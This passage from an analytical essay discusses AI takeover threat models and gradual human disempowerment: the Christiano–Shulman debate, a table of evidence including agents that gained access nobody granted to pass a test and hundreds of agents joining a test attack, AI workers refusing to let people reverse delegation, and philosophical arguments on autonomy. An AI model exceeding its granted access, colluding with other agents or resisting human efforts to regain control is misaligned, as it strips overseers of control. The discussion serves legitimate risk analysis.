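Some readers took Christiano's account to mean that people would merely become irrelevant. The researcher Carl Shulman objected to this reading in the comments on the LessWrong edition of *What failure looks like*. He argued that the story ends with AI systems in control of all the armies that matter, and that readers should know this. Christiano agreed that AI would end up controlling the military, but added that failure would probably come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for humanity to lose than an outright war.

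They also discussed how long people could remain in the first stage, with little influence but no violent takeover. Shulman thought this state was unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI systems would use them to build better ones and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano thought a takeover by robots might follow about a year after things went badly wrong, because technology would be advancing so fast by then. He still thought it more likely than not that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

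If Shulman is right, a gradual loss of control is a short stage before something else, and the last chance to act comes during that quiet stage. But his argument assumes very fast AI progress. If machines take decades to replace soldiers and power-station engineers, people could remain in partial control for a long time.

Several assumptions separate a society that depends on AI from one that AI systems have destroyed:

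| Assumption | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Some AI systems seek influence that nobody meant them to have | Some. The agents in the July incident gained access that nobody had given them, but used it to pass a test |
| They hide this until they can win | Weak. In most experiments on deception, researchers had prompted or guided the model |
| Many systems turn on people together | Some. About 700 agents joined one attack, but they all belonged to one company's test |
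| People have put such systems in charge of weapons and essential supplies | Little. The best evidence of fast delegation comes from software companies |
| The systems then kill people or take what they need to live | Theory only. It rests on the argument that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources |

Gradual delegation makes the fourth assumption more likely but does little to support the first and last, which need the argument about misaligned aims. Someone who thinks engineers will solve alignment can therefore worry about dependence on AI without expecting this ending.

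### Dependence without a disaster

In the third ending, people are healthy and well fed, but AI systems run everything that matters, without any dramatic event. This is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that even very heavy dependence on AI doesn't qualify while people still have a realistic way to regain their influence.

If a country left its courts to AI for 50 years and then wanted human judges again, it would have no judges or law professors. But it would still have its laws and the records of past cases, and AI systems that do what people ask could teach law to a new generation. The first human judges would be slow and would make more mistakes than the AI systems. After 20 years or so, the country could probably run its own courts. Lost skills make a return to human control slow and expensive, but still possible as long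 as AI systems can be relied on to teach them.

So something else has to keep people from going back:

- *The AI systems refuse.* The country is then in much the same position as Christiano's general.
- *The people who own the systems refuse.* Most people have then lost control, but to other people. Past rulers have fallen, though none of them had an army of machines.
- *Competition punishes anyone who goes back.* It might lose its trade or its independence to a rival, unless countries agreed to go back together and could check that everyone did.
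- *Nobody wants to go back.* People who have never made an important decision may not see why they should start.

Christiano relied mostly on the first of these obstacles in a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers and had no other way to get it done. If people tried to reverse the change, the workers could stop them. By then, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI system that wanted things to stay as they were. This is a good reason to expect the change to be permanent if the systems have wishes of their own about it. If they don't, having so many obedient workers would make it easier to change course.

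None of the four obstacles kills anyone. People might later lose their comfortable lives if they had to compete with machines for land and energy, as in the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. That outcome also assumes that nobody protects people's share, which no society has yet been in a position to test. If people stay comfortable, anyone who calls the loss of control a catastrophe has to argue that a comfortable life without control is itself catastrophic.

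### Whether comfort could make up for lost control

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI system that is much wiser than people and acts in their best interests. It advises them on what to eat, which job to take, whom to date and how to vote. People would do worse if they ignored it, so they stop deciding for themselves and gradually lose the ability to do so. Krook argues that no reward can adequately compensate for this loss of autonomy, by which he means the capacity to determine the course of one's own life.

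Krook's main example is the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that enslaved people were happy, and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. But this example proves less than Krook needs, because Douglass showed that slaveholders were wrong about how enslaved people felt, and those people also suffered beatings and saw their children sold. Krook's machine inflicts no such suffering, so he has to explain why losing autonomy would be bad for people who really were content.

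A better reason comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have wishes about their own wishes. A smoker may want a cigarette but also wish she didn't. According to Krook, a person shapes her own life partly by acting on these higher wishes. If a machine arranged both her life and her wishes, she might be satisfied with everything without having shaped any of it.

Even so, "no reward" is too strong. A mother who let an AI system choose all her dinners in return for a cure for her child's leukaemia would have made an excellent trade. Giving up her vote and her choice of work and husband would be a much greater loss. How bad it is to lose autonomy depends on which decisions a person gives up, what she gets for them and whether she can change her mind.

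Krook compares the machine's rule to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who cannot look after their own interests. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. She performed and earned millions but did not control her own money. Many people thought this was wrong despite her wealth, which supports Krook's argument. But a judge could end her conservatorship, and eventually did. If AI systems were the guardians of all humanity, no outside court could review the arrangement.

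One reply to Krook is that people already live under systems they do not control. A single voter in a country of 50 million has almost no effect on its laws, and nobody planned the world economy. Christiano himself expected legitimate arguments about whether the purposes of AI systems would be so much worse than those of company shareholders or corrupt officials. If people can live good lives without controlling these systems now, they might live equally good lives when machines are in control.

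The reply is right about individuals, but it leaves out what people can do together. Ten million voters can change a pension law, and the officials who wrote it will be old themselves one day. Shareholders and corrupt officials also die, quarrel and lose elections. AI systems might do none of these things, so a bad purpose could last much longer. People would lose the least control in areas they have never managed to steer together, such as how their language changes.

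The economist Robin Hanson makes a more radical objection. He regards advanced AI systems as a kind of descendant, and points out that earlier generations also lost control of the future to descendants whose values they did not share. If we insist that the future keep our values, we are asking for something no generation has had. Many people of 1700 would have been appalled by how their descendants worship, marry and govern themselves, but few people today think this makes the last three centuries a catastrophe.

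History partly supports Hanson. The preacher who feared in 1846 that there would be Black governors and judges predicted correctly, but he was wrong to fear it. However, human descendants resemble their ancestors in ways that AI systems might not. Humans feel pain, love their children and learn many of their values from their parents. Earlier generations also died of old age or illness, so their children could take their place without forcing them out. Hanson's argument is a reason to tolerate successors with strange values, but it does not justify tolerating successors who let people starve.

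His view also affects what counts as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* counts human extinction as one on the assumption that humanity's prospects would end with the species. Someone who thinks AI successors could continue those prospects has to say what the successors would need to inherit. Knowledge alone seems too little, because if the machines kept every book and symphony but felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy them.
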